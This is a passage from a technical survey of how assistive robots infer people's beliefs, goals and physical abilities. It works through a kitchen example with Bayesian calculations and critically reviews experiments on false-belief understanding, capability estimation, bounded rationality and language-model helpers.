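Actions are evidence about beliefs as well as goals. If she had gone to the right cupboard instead, and the chances were reversed, the probability that she knew about the move would have risen from 0.10 to 0.36. An unexpected action like this can show the robot that its record of her beliefs is out of date, perhaps because someone else told her about the move.

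The formula multiplies $P(b)$ by $P(g)$, which assumes that what she wants has no bearing on what she knows. This assumption can be wrong, since someone who wants tea is more likely to have asked where it is. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a joint prior for beliefs and desires, which allows for such a connection. Even if the two start out independent, they become dependent once the robot sees her act. After she has opened the left cupboard, learning that she wants tea would raise the probability of the old belief to 0.99, and the robot could tell her where the tea is with little risk of repeating what she already knows.

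### False-belief tests on robots

Leonardo used the person's record to interpret what they were doing and its own record to decide how to help. In one example, a person wants cookies and starts working on the lock of box A, unaware that someone has moved the cookies to box B and put chips in their place. Leonardo infers from the lock that the person wants to open box A, and from the person's record that they expect to find cookies inside. It then uses its own record to locate the cookies and helps the person get them. If it had used its own record throughout, it would have concluded that the person wanted chips.

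Breazeal and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a live partner, and also put 20 people in the robot's position. They couldn't talk, but they could gesture or hand over one snack from a supply beside them. Of the 20, 16 handed over the right snack when their partner had the right belief about the boxes, and 14 did when the partner had missed a swap. In the third task, the partner had again missed the swap and went first to a box that held only a key. Thirteen people gave the right snack, and five more pointed to something useful, such as the right lock or key.

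The fourth task had two partners, only one of whom had seen the swap. They came in separately and both tried to open the same box, which meant that one wanted cookies and the other wanted chips. Fourteen participants gave the right snack to the partner with the false belief, and 13 gave the right snack to the partner with the true belief. Four gave the second partner the wrong snack.

Leonardo responded correctly in all four tasks. It used a remote control to open a small box holding the right snack. Without one, it pointed to the right place, or did nothing if the partner was already there.

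This doesn't show that Leonardo was better than people at understanding beliefs. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where things were and who had seen what, which is easy for a computer. The hard part for a robot is seeing what happened, and ten motion-capture cameras largely removed that difficulty by tracking reflective markers on the objects and on the partners' headbands and gloves. The paper also gives only one outcome per task, with no success rate over repeated trials. The experiment is good evidence that the reasoning works when tracking is almost perfect.

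Keeping a second record also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. In another experiment, a teacher put pegs into every block with a hole except a blue one. A barrier hid the blue block from the teacher but not from the learner. A learner who ignores the barrier might learn the rule "fill all but blue", while one who considers what the teacher can see might learn "fill them all". A simulated Leonardo favoured "fill them all" when it used its record of what the teacher knew and "all but blue" when it didn't.

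Breazeal and colleagues report that, across their tasks, the robot's rule always matched the one people chose most often. This match is weak for the blue block, where only 6 of the 20 people who watched a live teacher chose a rule that took the teacher's view and 13 chose various rules that fitted neither explanation. In a second task, where the teacher attended only to the blocks on their own side, 16 of 20 chose a rule that took the teacher's view, compared with 7 of 21 who saw only pictures of the result.

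### Probabilities instead of a single belief

Leonardo's second record held one version of what the person believed. Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave the robot a probability for each possible state of the world as the person might see it. With the sum over earlier states written out, the update is

$b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t|x_t,y) Σ_{y'} P(x_t,y|x_{t-1},y',a_{t-1}) b_{t-1}(y')$

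In this formula, $y$ is a possible location for a toy, $x_t$ is where the person is, $o_t$ is what they can observe from there and $a_{t-1}$ is their last action. The sum carries the person's old probabilities forward, allowing for the chance that the toy has moved. The first factor adjusts those probabilities to fit what the person can now see. A person outside the room sees nothing that favours one location over another. The model then infers beliefs and preferences together from the whole sequence of movements, so later actions can change its estimate of what the person believed earlier.

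The researchers tested the model on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to one of two boxes. A "searcher" wanted the toy on some visits and not on others, and a "tricker" sometimes moved it while the searcher was out. When the searcher had a false belief half of the time, the model inferred one about half of the time, and its estimates were also close at other rates. But matching overall rates doesn't prove that the model was right on each visit. Its estimates of preferences were less accurate when it made them at every step instead of only beside a box. When the searcher wanted the toy half of the time, the model's estimate was 40% or less.

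The simulated searcher also followed a convenient rule, going to the box where it thought the toy was if it wanted the toy and to the other box if it didn't. A real person who doesn't want a toy will often go to neither box.

Hellou and colleagues then ran the model on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two people playing the searcher and the tricker. The searcher put a red ball in a box, then either left or stayed in the room while the tricker moved it. In both cases the searcher ended up beside the original box. When he had left the room, Pepper inferred that he wanted the ball and had a false belief about where it was, and pointed to the box that now held it. When he had watched the move, Pepper inferred that he wasn't interested in the ball and said so.

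The robot was right to interpret the same final position in two different ways, but its second conclusion was less well supported. Someone who watches a ball leave a box and then walks up to that box may want the box itself, and the model didn't include that possibility. The demonstration used scripted actors and specially marked boxes, and the researchers left a user study for later.

### Working back from a surprise

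A robot can also wait until a person does something unexpected and then look for an explanation. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, 2011), when a teammate departed from the plan, the robot simulated several hypothetical versions of that person's thinking and looked for the most likely cause. Some versions differed in what the person knew, while others kept the knowledge the same but varied how the person acted on it, because people who know the same things may still do a job in a different order.

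This second group matters because a robot that checks only for false beliefs will often see one where there is none. If the woman goes to the fridge before the cupboard, she may prefer to get the milk first. In an experiment, people judged robots with this ability to be more natural and intelligent teammates than robots that said nothing about the surprise or only pointed it out. These ratings measure how the robot came across, and a plausible explanation can earn a good rating even if it is wrong.

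### Whether people benefit

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared robots that took account of a person's beliefs, desires, both or neither. In their online study, each of 110 people worked with one of four virtual robots to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants first saw where the toys were. Fog then covered the scene, the program swapped the toys, and the robot asked which side it should start on.

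- The robot that considered both beliefs and desires went to the chosen side, reported the swap and asked whether to pick up this toy or go to the other one.
- The robot that considered only beliefs reported the swap and picked up the toy it had found.
- The robot that considered only desires went to the chosen side and said it was picking up the object the person had suggested, although it was the wrong toy.
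- The robot that considered neither went to the side the person hadn't chosen and said only that it was picking up the object.

Participants then rated how well the robot seemed to understand them and how easy its behaviour was to follow and predict. The robot that considered both beliefs and desires scored higher on both measures than the last two robots, but not significantly higher than the robot that considered only beliefs. The researchers had also predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but the results did not confirm this.

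The experiment doesn't show that beliefs matter more than desires, because the robots differed in what they said as well as in how they reasoned. Only the first two robots told people about the swap. A robot with no model of anyone's beliefs could have done the same by following the rule "if an object isn't where it was, announce it". One of the four questions used to measure understanding was how far the robot had helped the person understand changes in the environment, which favoured the robots that mentioned them.

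It is still useful in practice to know that people prefer a robot that tells them when something relevant has changed. A belief model could also let the robot stay quiet when they already know, but the study couldn't test this because everyone in it had missed the swap. The researchers would have needed another group who had watched it happen.

### Foreseeing mistakes and dangers

All of these robots dealt with a false belief after it had formed. Favier and colleagues designed a planner that looks for false beliefs in advance. It accounts for the person having to leave the kitchen to fetch the pasta, and it keeps separate records for the robot and the person through each possible course of events. If the person would come back with a false belief, the planner checks whether this would affect the shared task. A person who doesn't know that the robot has added salt may add more, so that false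 belief matters. If the robot has also wiped the counter, it does no harm for the person not to know, because wiping the counter isn't part of the shared task.

When the false belief matters, the planner can have the robot mention the salt before the person makes the mistake, or wait to add it until the person is back and can watch. Waiting prevents the false belief without the robot having to say anything. It would also have worked in the cupboard case, if the robot had moved the woman's tea only after she returned.

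The planner prepares for each choice the person might make, such as adding the salt before going for the pasta, instead of assuming that it can tell the person what to do. However, Favier and colleagues assume that the robot already has a good model of how the person does the task. They also treat the person and robot as taking turns, though in a kitchen the two will often act at the same time.

False beliefs can also be dangerous. Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, built a robot that watches for obstacles a person hasn't seen. In their main scenario, someone walks towards a couch and a ball on the floor is in the way. The robot treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination. It can't tell how far down the person is looking, so it tries a range of angles.

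For each combination, the robot runs a simulation in two steps. It first plans a route using only the objects the person could see, since this is the path they would think was safe. It then moves the simulated person along that path in the full scene, including the ball. If the simulated person hits something, the robot simulates its own possible actions until it finds one that prevents the collision. The robot had no loudspeaker and could only drive up to objects, so it would stand near the ball, where the person would see the robot and walk around it.

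The researchers ran 180 simulations and discarded 13 in which the robot detected no intention. In the remaining 167, it classified the situation correctly 79.64% of the time. It missed no dangers, but about two in five of its warnings were false (a reported precision of 0.61). These figures imply that about 53 of the runs were dangerous and 114 were safe, and that the robot raised a false alarm in roughly 30% of the safe ones.

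The robot missed no dangers in 53 runs, which is encouraging, but a robot that misses one danger in fifty would still have about a one-in-three chance of the same result. When the robot detected a collision, it found a suitable action only about 85% of the time, so detecting a danger didn't guarantee preventing it. It took 0.75 seconds on average to go from detection to action.

The false alarms came mostly from rough estimates of size and distance, not from mistakes about what the person wanted. They would still matter in a home, because a robot that keeps driving into someone's path for no reason is a nuisance and might itself be a hazard to an unsteady person.

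The trials with people were small. Six people steered a figure through the simulation with a view that hid the ball, and all six avoided the ball once the robot appeared. Five others walked across a real room while reading, with instructions to ignore a backpack on the floor. The robot moved towards the backpack each time, and all five carried on to their chair, some startled. There was no comparison group without the robot, so it isn't clear how many would have tripped without it. Zapata and colleagues also assumed throughout that the person would take the risky path, so they didn't test whether the robot could predict which path someone would choose.

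### Language models as judges of mental states

All the systems above required their designers to list in advance what a person could believe. Language models don't need such a list, and their training data includes many stories about people with mistaken beliefs. It would be convenient if a robot could describe the scene to a language model and ask what the person believes.

*Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting early results. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that language models could solve false-belief tasks, but Tomer Ullman in 2023, and Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati in 2024, found that the models' apparently strong performance collapsed after trivial changes to the task.

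If the cupboards in the story had glass doors, almost every word would stay the same, but the woman could see where the tea is. A model that has learned how such stories usually go may still answer that she will look on the left. Homes are full of small variations like this, so a robot needs a method that handles them reliably. The particular models in these studies are now out of date, but the objection applies to any model that has passed only the standard version of a test.

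Shaji and colleagues tested newer language models with a game instead of stories. Two players had to change the colours of four boxes to match four others. One player had an axe and the other a pickaxe, and each sometimes needed materials that only the other could collect. The models moved, talked and picked things up by calling software functions, and they could also write private notes. The researchers looked for five kinds of behaviour in the records, including taking the partner's perspective, asking for clarification, and theory of mind, which they defined as attributing mental states beyond what the partner had said or shown.

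The three models were Qwen3-Coder-480B, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2. Each played with a copy of itself for up to 30 minutes. They came out between July and October 2025, about a year ago, so the results may not hold for newer models.

| Model | Games completed | Average time | Behaviour towards the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 8.4 minutes | Balanced; often recovered from errors and suggested alternatives |
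| MiniMax-M2 | 96.3% | 8.5 minutes | Least perspective-taking and theory of mind; often worked alone |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 23.2 minutes | Most clarification and planning around the partner; lost track of the task |

MiniMax-M2 showed much less sign of considering its partner than the other two models, yet it finished almost as many games as GLM-4.6. Qwen3-Coder paid the most attention to its partner in several respects but failed half the time, partly because it failed to keep track of which tools and actions it had. In this game, how much a model talked about its partner poorly predicted whether it would succeed. The task may not have required much understanding of the other player.

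Other language models did the labelling. The researchers measured how well the models' labels agreed with one human annotator's using Cohen's kappa, $κ = (P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from fair to substantial. These scores may be slightly too high, because for each behaviour the researchers kept whichever labelling set-up agreed best with the annotator on those same transcripts.

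Theory of mind was the rarest of the five behaviours, and the labelling mostly limited it to remarks about emotions, such as noticing that a partner seemed frustrated. The labels also recorded that a model had attributed a mental state to its partner, but not whether the attribution was correct. That would need to be established before a robot acted on it.

Shaji and colleagues call the behaviours emergent because nobody had trained the models specifically to produce them. But the models had instructions to be humanlike, to pay attention to what others were saying and doing, and to make their plans known, so some of the behaviour may have come from following those instructions.

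Twenty-seven people also played the game with GLM-4.6. They generally rated it well and liked that it stated its plans and took the initiative. Some found that it didn't understand the game well enough and had to give it detailed instructions, and others wanted it to work with them more and act on its own less. The participants were students and research staff playing a game, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how an older person would feel about such a partner in a kitchen.

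The game also left out the two hardest parts of the cupboard problem. The models received events as text, so they never had to work out from a camera image what their partner could see. And the researchers didn't arrange for a player to miss a change and then act on a false belief. A fair test would show a model pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the person saw the tea being moved. Until a model passes such tests, it seems safer to keep the second record in ordinary software, which can log what the woman was present for, and let the language model suggest what she might be trying to do.

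## Estimating what the person can and cannot do

A person may know where the kettle is and still be unable to get it. The 0.89 probability that the woman in the invented kitchen wanted soup depended on her being able to reach the high shelf. If she can't lift her arm, opening the low cupboard is much weaker evidence of what she wants, so the robot has to estimate her abilities along with her goal.

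### How limits change what people do

The simplest way to represent a physical limit is to shrink the *choice set*, meaning the actions open to the person when she chose. If a shelf is beyond her reach, reaching for it is left out of the sum in the Boltzmann rule. Many limits make an action harder but not impossible. If she can reach the shelf but it hurts, the action stays in the set with a lower value. If the pain takes one point off the value of reaching, whatever she wants, then the probability that she wants soup, given that she opened the low cupboard, is 0.79 instead of 0.89. Similarly, each step lowers an action's value more for a slow walker, so she will favour whatever is near.

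A person with limited skill can usually still attempt an action but is less likely to succeed. Someone with shaky hands can pour from a full kettle but may spill it. The human model therefore needs a probability of success for each action. Strictly, it needs two, because the person chooses based on her own estimate of her chances, while her real chances determine what happens next.

Limited planning ability reduces how far ahead a person looks. She may put a pan on the hob, turn on the heat, and only then find that the stock is in the freezer. Limited attention further reduces her options, since she can't choose to use a kettle she hasn't noticed, even if it's in plain view.

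Time and rules also limit what able people can do. If a taxi is coming in ten minutes, she won't start a soup that takes forty, even if she wants it. A doctor's order not to lift heavy things rules out lifting a heavy pot just as a weak arm does, and a robot that only watches her movements can't tell the two apart. The difference hardly matters for the pot, because the robot can lift it for her either way. But if the doctor has told her to avoid salt, a robot that sees her leave the salt on the high shelf and hands it down to her is working against her.

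### One calculation for goal and ability

Suppose the robot is certain that she can't reach the high shelf, so she can only open the low cupboard or wait. With the same values as before, she opens the cupboard with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) = 0.731$ if she wants tea and $e^3/(e^3 + e^0) = 0.953$ if she wants soup. If she does open it, the probability that she wants soup rises only slightly, from 0.5 to $0.953/(0.953 + 0.731) = 0.57$.

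A robot will rarely be certain about someone's shoulder. If it gives the limit a probability of 0.5, it can apply Bayes' rule to each combination of a goal $g$ and an ability $c$:

$P(g,c|a) ∝ P(a|g,c)P(g)P(c)$

| What she wants | Can she reach the shelf? | Probability before | Chance of opening the low cupboard | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.27 |
| Tea | Yes | 0.25 | 0.114 | 0.04 |
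| Soup | No | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.35 |
| Soup | Yes | 0.25 | 0.909 | 0.34 |

The two soup rows add up to 0.69, and the two rows where she can't reach add up to 0.62. The robot has learned about both her goal and her shoulder from one movement, and its estimates of the two now depend on each other. If she then says that she wants tea, the probability of the limit rises to 0.86. If she says soup, it falls to 0.51, because someone making soup would open the low cupboard whatever the state of her shoulder.

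A robot should therefore estimate goals and abilities together. If it assumes she has full reach, it will conclude that she wants soup. That goal explains why she chose the low cupboard, so the robot will have almost no reason to suspect a problem with her shoulder and correct its mistake.

Repeated observations help, because what she wants changes from morning to morning while a bad shoulder tends to stay bad. Suppose she is equally likely to want tea or soup each day, and she opens the low cupboard first five mornings in a row. The robot's estimate of the probability that she has the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If she opens the low cupboard first again on the sixth morning, the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants soup is only 0.58. To benefit from repetition, the robot has to keep its estimate of her abilities from one day to the next but estimate her goal anew each morning.

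Removing an action from the model causes a problem, though, when she reaches for the shelf and misses. If the model assumes that people never attempt what they can't do, it gives a failed reach zero probability and can't explain it. Yet a failed reach is about the best evidence the robot could get, since it shows both that she wants something on the shelf and that she can't get it.

### Learning each other's limits

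Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, avoid this problem by defining capability as the probability that an action succeeds when someone tries it. Their model is called the TICC-POMDP, for trust, intent and capability calibration. It splits what happens after an action into two parts:

$P(s'|s,a) = Σ_{ã} P(s'|s,ã)P(ã|a)$

Here $a$ is what the person tries to do and $ã$ is the result, success or failure. The first factor is the physics of the room, such as where the kettle ends up if the person gets hold of it. The second is the person's capability. Because the two are separate, the robot can keep its estimate of the person when the room changes, or its model of the room when a different person walks in.

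The robot estimates the second factor, the person's chance of success, by dividing her successes by her attempts. Both counts start with some imaginary attempts that represent the robot's prior. If it starts with four successful reaches and one failed one, it estimates her chance of success at 0.8, and three failures in a row lower this to 0.5.

To keep the model small, Lee and colleagues assume the chance of success depends only on the action and not on the situation. In the kitchen, this would lead the robot to mistake a constraint for a limit on the woman's capability. If delivery boxes stood in front of the shelf, the robot would lower its estimate of her reach, and after someone cleared them away, it would keep underestimating her until it had seen enough successful reaches. Lee and colleagues say the assumption isn't strictly necessary, so a builder could drop it, but the robot would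 then have more to learn.

The person may also be wrong about what the robot can do. The TICC-POMDP therefore has three hidden variables: what the person wants this time, what she can do, and what she believes the robot can do. At each step, the robot earns an extra reward that increases with the overlap between her belief $q$ about its abilities and the truth $p$, measured as $Σ_i \min(p_i,q_i)$. This can make it worthwhile for the robot to use a turn to show that it can't do something.

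*Getting to Know One Another* tests this with people in a tabletop shopping game with a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Only the person saw the shopping list, and they couldn't tell the robot what was on it. People weren't allowed to pick up a corrosive cleaning agent, and the robot couldn't pick up small sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks that showed only under ultraviolet light, so people picked a good one half of the time and the robot 80% of the time. Each partner had six turns and each list had eight or nine items, so neither could finish alone. Instead of picking something, a person could signal that they wanted an item but couldn't take it, and the robot could signal the same by hovering over the sweets.

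Twenty-eight people each played five rounds. Half the people played with the TICC robot, and the other half played with a robot that inferred the list but had no model of anyone's abilities. After the researchers removed four people who failed a consistency check, the TICC teams scored higher over the last three rounds combined. Only the fourth round showed a significant difference on its own.

People also trusted the TICC robot more at the end, but the evidence for this is weaker. Trust was one of four survey questions, and the other three, including one on whether the robot understood what the person could do, showed no significant difference. The p-value for trust was 0.037, which would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that Lee and colleagues applied to the scores.

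The simpler robot lacked both the capability model and the reward for correcting people's beliefs about it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The game was also easier for the robot than a kitchen would be. The limits were fixed rules, and participants knew their own. A signal that means "I want this but can't take it" gives the robot both the goal and the limit, but a woman with a stiff shoulder may not send one.

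### People who go wrong in regular ways

The Boltzmann rule treats a person's mistakes as independent of one another, but real mistakes tend to repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. A robot that knows the person is going to work and uses the Boltzmann rule will still predict B on the fifth day, because the rule doesn't connect one day's choice with the next.

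Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single paths:

$P(π) ∝ \exp(β J(π))$

$J(π)$ is the total reward a person can expect from following policy $π$. The robot treats policies with higher $J(π)$ as more probable, but assumes the person has a single policy and sticks to it. Each action she takes rules out the policies that don't fit, and the robot predicts her next action from those that remain. After she has taken route A for four days, most of the remaining policies have her take it again.

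There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that receives the situation and a string of random numbers. Each string produces a different policy, and the training favours policies that earn a high reward while keeping them varied. The method needs no human data if the designers know what the person is trying to achieve.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their new model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next move no better than random guessing. The new model adapted within a single game of under three minutes and did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate a large set of human games. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that the ordinary model's failure is a problem for goal inference, because a model that can't explain what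 people do when their goal is known is unlikely to give the right answer when it is used to infer an unknown goal.

The evidence that this produces a better partner is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan tested collaboration only with a simulated human, a network trained to copy real players. Partners trained with the new model did better than those trained with the ordinary one. But a version that remembered what its partner had done earlier in the game did about as well as one that didn't, so adapting to the individual brought no visible benefit. They suspect this is because the version with memory was hard to train.

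Some human mistakes follow a known pattern. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a cup-stacking game in which people could build a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but most of the 50 people asked online preferred the stable one. The ordinary Boltzmann rule can't reproduce this result, because at any noise level it predicts that at most half of people will choose the option with the lower average.

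Kwon and colleagues used Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model from behavioural economics, to work out how the options might look to the person. It bends the rewards and the probabilities before they enter the Boltzmann rule:

$v(R) = R^m$ for gains, $v(R) = -k(-R)^n$ for losses

$w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1-p)^γ)^{1/γ}$

When $m$ and $n$ are below 1, each additional point matters less than the one before, and $k$ sets how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. When $γ$ is below 1, the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. If $m$ is one half and the probabilities are not distorted, the sure 20 points have a subjective value of 4.5 and the gamble has a subjective value of 2.0.

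Kwon and colleagues report that the risk-aware model matched people's choices much better than the ordinary one, but they tested it on the same choices they had used to set its parameters. With only two options and several adjustable parameters, a close fit was almost guaranteed. Their laboratory test is more convincing. Ten people built towers with a robot arm, and in 75% of trials they chose the stable tower. The robot with the ordinary model kept reaching for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The researchers took the shorter distance as a sign of safety because the arm had to detour whenever it got in someone's way.

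Whether such behaviour is a mistake depends on which rewards are counted. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light. Running a red would mean a $500 fine, and stopping would mean a late fee on a rental car. Most chose to stop even when the chance of a red light was 5%, which Kwon and colleagues count as suboptimal. But drivers may also dislike breaking the law or fear a crash, and the calculation included neither. In the kitchen, a woman who won't climb on a stool to get the kettle, although she would probably be fine, may be weighing the risk of a broken hip correctly. The robot can predict her behaviour either way, but it should be slower to conclude that she is biased and needs correcting.

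### Plans that fail

Some behaviour looks aimless because the person didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this by giving the imagined person a search budget, a random limit on how many future situations they consider before acting. When the budget runs out, the person sets off towards the most promising situation found so far. They plan again when that partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

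The observer keeps several hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. It extends the plans as it sees new actions and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them. It assumes randomness in the planning rather than in the individual steps, which matters when someone turns back. In one maze, a figure goes after a blue gem, finds a second locked door and returns for a key it had passed. Under the Boltzmann rule, the return is explained as random undoing of earlier steps, and another gem is still rated the more likely goal. Under the planning model, the return is explained as the figure having just realised that it needs the key.

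The method can also infer a goal that the person will never reach. In another maze, the figure uses its only key on the first door to the blue gem and gets stuck because it needed two more keys. The model still identifies the blue gem as the goal. Eight people judged ten paths through these mazes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the planning model and 0.51 with the Boltzmann version.

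The model is also fast enough for a robot to use. In the maze world it took 3.3 seconds to start up, while an unaided Boltzmann version spent nearly an hour computing values for every situation and still hadn't converged. When five other people steered the figure, the model used the first three quarters of each path to rank the possible goals. It ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a block-stacking game with five. These were small pilot groups, and the goals came from a short fixed list.

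Someone can also plan carefully with a wrong idea of how things work. Lee and colleagues mention this as one reason why people's behaviour can look poor, citing a 2018 proposal by Reddy, Dragan and Levine to infer people's beliefs about dynamics from what they do. "Dynamics" here means $T$, the rule for what each action leads to. The robot calculates the value of the woman's actions using her version, $\hat{T}$, instead of the real one:

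$P(a|s,g,\hat{T}) ∝ \exp(β Q_{\hat{T}}(s,a,g))$

Suppose she has a new induction hob that heats much faster than her old electric ring. She turns it to full and goes to lay the table, and the soup boils over. A robot that assumes she understands the hob has to conclude that she didn't mind the mess. But a robot that allows for $\hat{T}$ can conclude that she wanted a gentle simmer and expected the hob to heat slowly. Her idea of her own strength is also part of $\hat{T}$. The TICC-POMDP leaves this out because it assumes that each partner knows their own abilities, but a person recovering from a stroke might not.

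A robot could in principle combine all of these models, but it would then have many possible explanations for one open cupboard: a bad shoulder, a habit, a dislike of stools, or not having thought of the kettle. It couldn't tell from a single action which was right. A robot in someone's home starts with no data, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters in their model could overfit if the robot has too little.

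### Simulated partners with physical limits

Most tests of helper robots pair the robot with a partner who has the same abilities. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHAIC, a simulated world where the partner has a physical limit that the helper has to discover by watching. One partner is a child 1.2 metres tall who can reach up to 1.5 metres. Another uses a wheelchair, can also reach up to 1.5 metres, can't pick things up from the floor and gets stuck behind furniture. A third has a sixth of the normal strength, and a fourth is pushing a bicycle while minding a child who may run off.

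These partners can attempt actions beyond their limits. The chance of success is $\exp(-δ/α)/β$, where $δ$ is how far the action exceeds the limit and $α$ and $β$ are constants (this $β$ is unrelated to rationality). It is therefore worth it for a partner to try reaching a shelf that is slightly too high, and the helper may see the attempt fail. The helper gets only camera and depth images from its own position. In the strongest language-model design, one network classified the partner's actions, including failed attempts to pick something up or put it down, and GPT-4 decided what the helper should do.

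Each task involved carrying objects to a goal location before time ran out. The oracle in the table identifies everything it sees and has full information about which objects the partner wants and how the task is progressing.

| Task | Objects delivered, partner alone | With random helper | With GPT-4 helper | With oracle | GPT-4 helper's deliveries that the partner wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
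| Partner with no limits | 53% | 52% | 65% | 77% | 25% |
| Child, objects in high places | 30% | 27% | 38% | 49% | 29% |
| Child, goal location high up | 28% | 33% | 36% | 61% | 35% |
| Wheelchair user, obstacles between rooms | 7% | 21% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Weak partner moving furniture | 17% | 48% | 69% | 76% | not reported |

The GPT-4 helper was useful in every task, but much of the benefit came from having any helper at all. Even the random helper nearly tripled the amount of furniture moved. In the first two tasks, the GPT-4 helper was hardly better than the random one at bringing things the partner wanted (25% against 24%, and 29% against 29%). The network that classified the partner's actions had scored 86% in its own test, but during the tasks the partner was often too far away or partly hidden.

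The obvious way to help the wheelchair user is to clear the obstacles first so that he can do the rest himself. The language-model helpers often ignored him and carried objects on their own. A similar helper that fed camera images directly to GPT-4o did slightly worse than no helper when the child's goal location was high up (26% against 28%). It tended to follow its partner without working out what the partner wanted, and sometimes blocked the way.

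GPT-4 and GPT-4o date from well before today's models, so their scores are of limited interest now. The benchmark scores deliveries, wanted objects and, in the shopping task, how long the child was away, but not whether the helper correctly identified the partner's limit. A newer model could still do very well just by carrying the right things quickly. The partners also follow handwritten rules. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the partners' behaviour less varied than people's, and that some effects of a physical limit are hard to simulate.

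### Help that nobody needed

A robot that estimates someone can't do a task will tend to do it for them. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, object to assistants that simply take over. Being treated as disabled can hurt a person's self-esteem and sense of self-sufficiency, and someone who never gets to do a task loses the chance to practise it. A slightly too pessimistic estimate could cause these harms to a person who was managing well.

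The robot describes the person with six numbers between 0 and 1, for how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. This is better than a single label because the robot can rate her as unable to open the microwave but still able to turn it off. A neural network estimates the six numbers and her current goal together from the last few steps.

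They then penalize unnecessary help. In training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if she could have done it herself. Ignoring smaller penalties, helping raises the expected score unless the helper estimates a more than two-thirds chance that she can manage alone. In one example, the simulated person carries a potato to the microwave and can't open the door. A helper trained without the penalty opens it and later switches the microwave off as well, while one trained with the penalty only opens the door.

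When Cao and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the team completed only 18% of tasks, apparently because the helper had never learned to be useful. Letting the helper learn to help first and adding the penalty afterwards raised this to 48%, about the same as without any penalty. Removing the capability estimate from an earlier version of the helper lowered its completion rate from 42% to 37%.

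Their score for how much of the help was necessary rose slightly with the penalty, from 0.455 to 0.498. Their formula counts failed tasks as zero, so the score shouldn't be higher than the completion rate, but the final helper has a score of 0.498 and a completion rate of 0.483. They must have calculated the score in some other way, which makes it hard to say what share of the help was needed.

The evaluation also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could have finished alone and a good helper should do nothing. The remaining tasks still included steps that the person could manage, so the test does cover excessive help, but not help for someone who needed none.

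No real people took part, and the penalty stands in for their feelings. It assumes that everyone minds help they don't need, but some people would be glad to have the kettle brought to them at the end of a long day, so the penalty should probably differ from person to person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose method could let an assistant detect that someone's plan is about to fail, ask designers to protect the autonomy of the people being helped and to make sure they consent.

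This simulation also could not show anyone losing a skill, because it fixed the person's abilities at the start of each round. Over months in a real home, the robot's help could prevent it from correcting a wrong estimate. If it fetches the kettle every morning, it never sees the woman reach for the shelf, so a robot that learns by counting attempts could miss that her shoulder has healed. A builder can reduce this risk by giving old observations less weight over time, so that the robot gradually becomes less sure of the limit, and by having it give her the chance to try when a failed attempt would do no harm.

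## Whether a robot can take a person's goals as its own

A robot that has correctly inferred a person's goal still needs a rule for turning that goal into a suitable one of its own. Without such a rule, it may grab what she was reaching for, as Cog did. Researchers have proposed several rules, which differ mainly in how far the robot may depart from what the person asks for.

### Three meanings of "its own"

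In the weakest sense, a robot has a person's goal if it represents the goal, for instance as a probability of 0.89 that the woman in the invented kitchen wants soup. In a stronger sense, the goal also drives the robot's behaviour. The robot picks actions because they bring the goal closer, and tries something else when they fail. Current robots can meet both conditions, as BALI did in the cooking trials.

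The strongest sense is *commitment* to a joint activity. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this "shared cooperative activity" and set out conditions for it in 1992. Two people who paint a house together in this way each intend that they paint it together, fit their plans to each other's, and are ready to help if the other has difficulty. All of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman contrasts them with two singers who follow each other closely through a duet but would not help if the other stumbled.

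The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks this willingness to share goals sets humans apart from other apes. In an experiment he published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult stopped taking part halfway through a joint task. Toddlers tried to bring the adult back in, but young chimpanzees never did.

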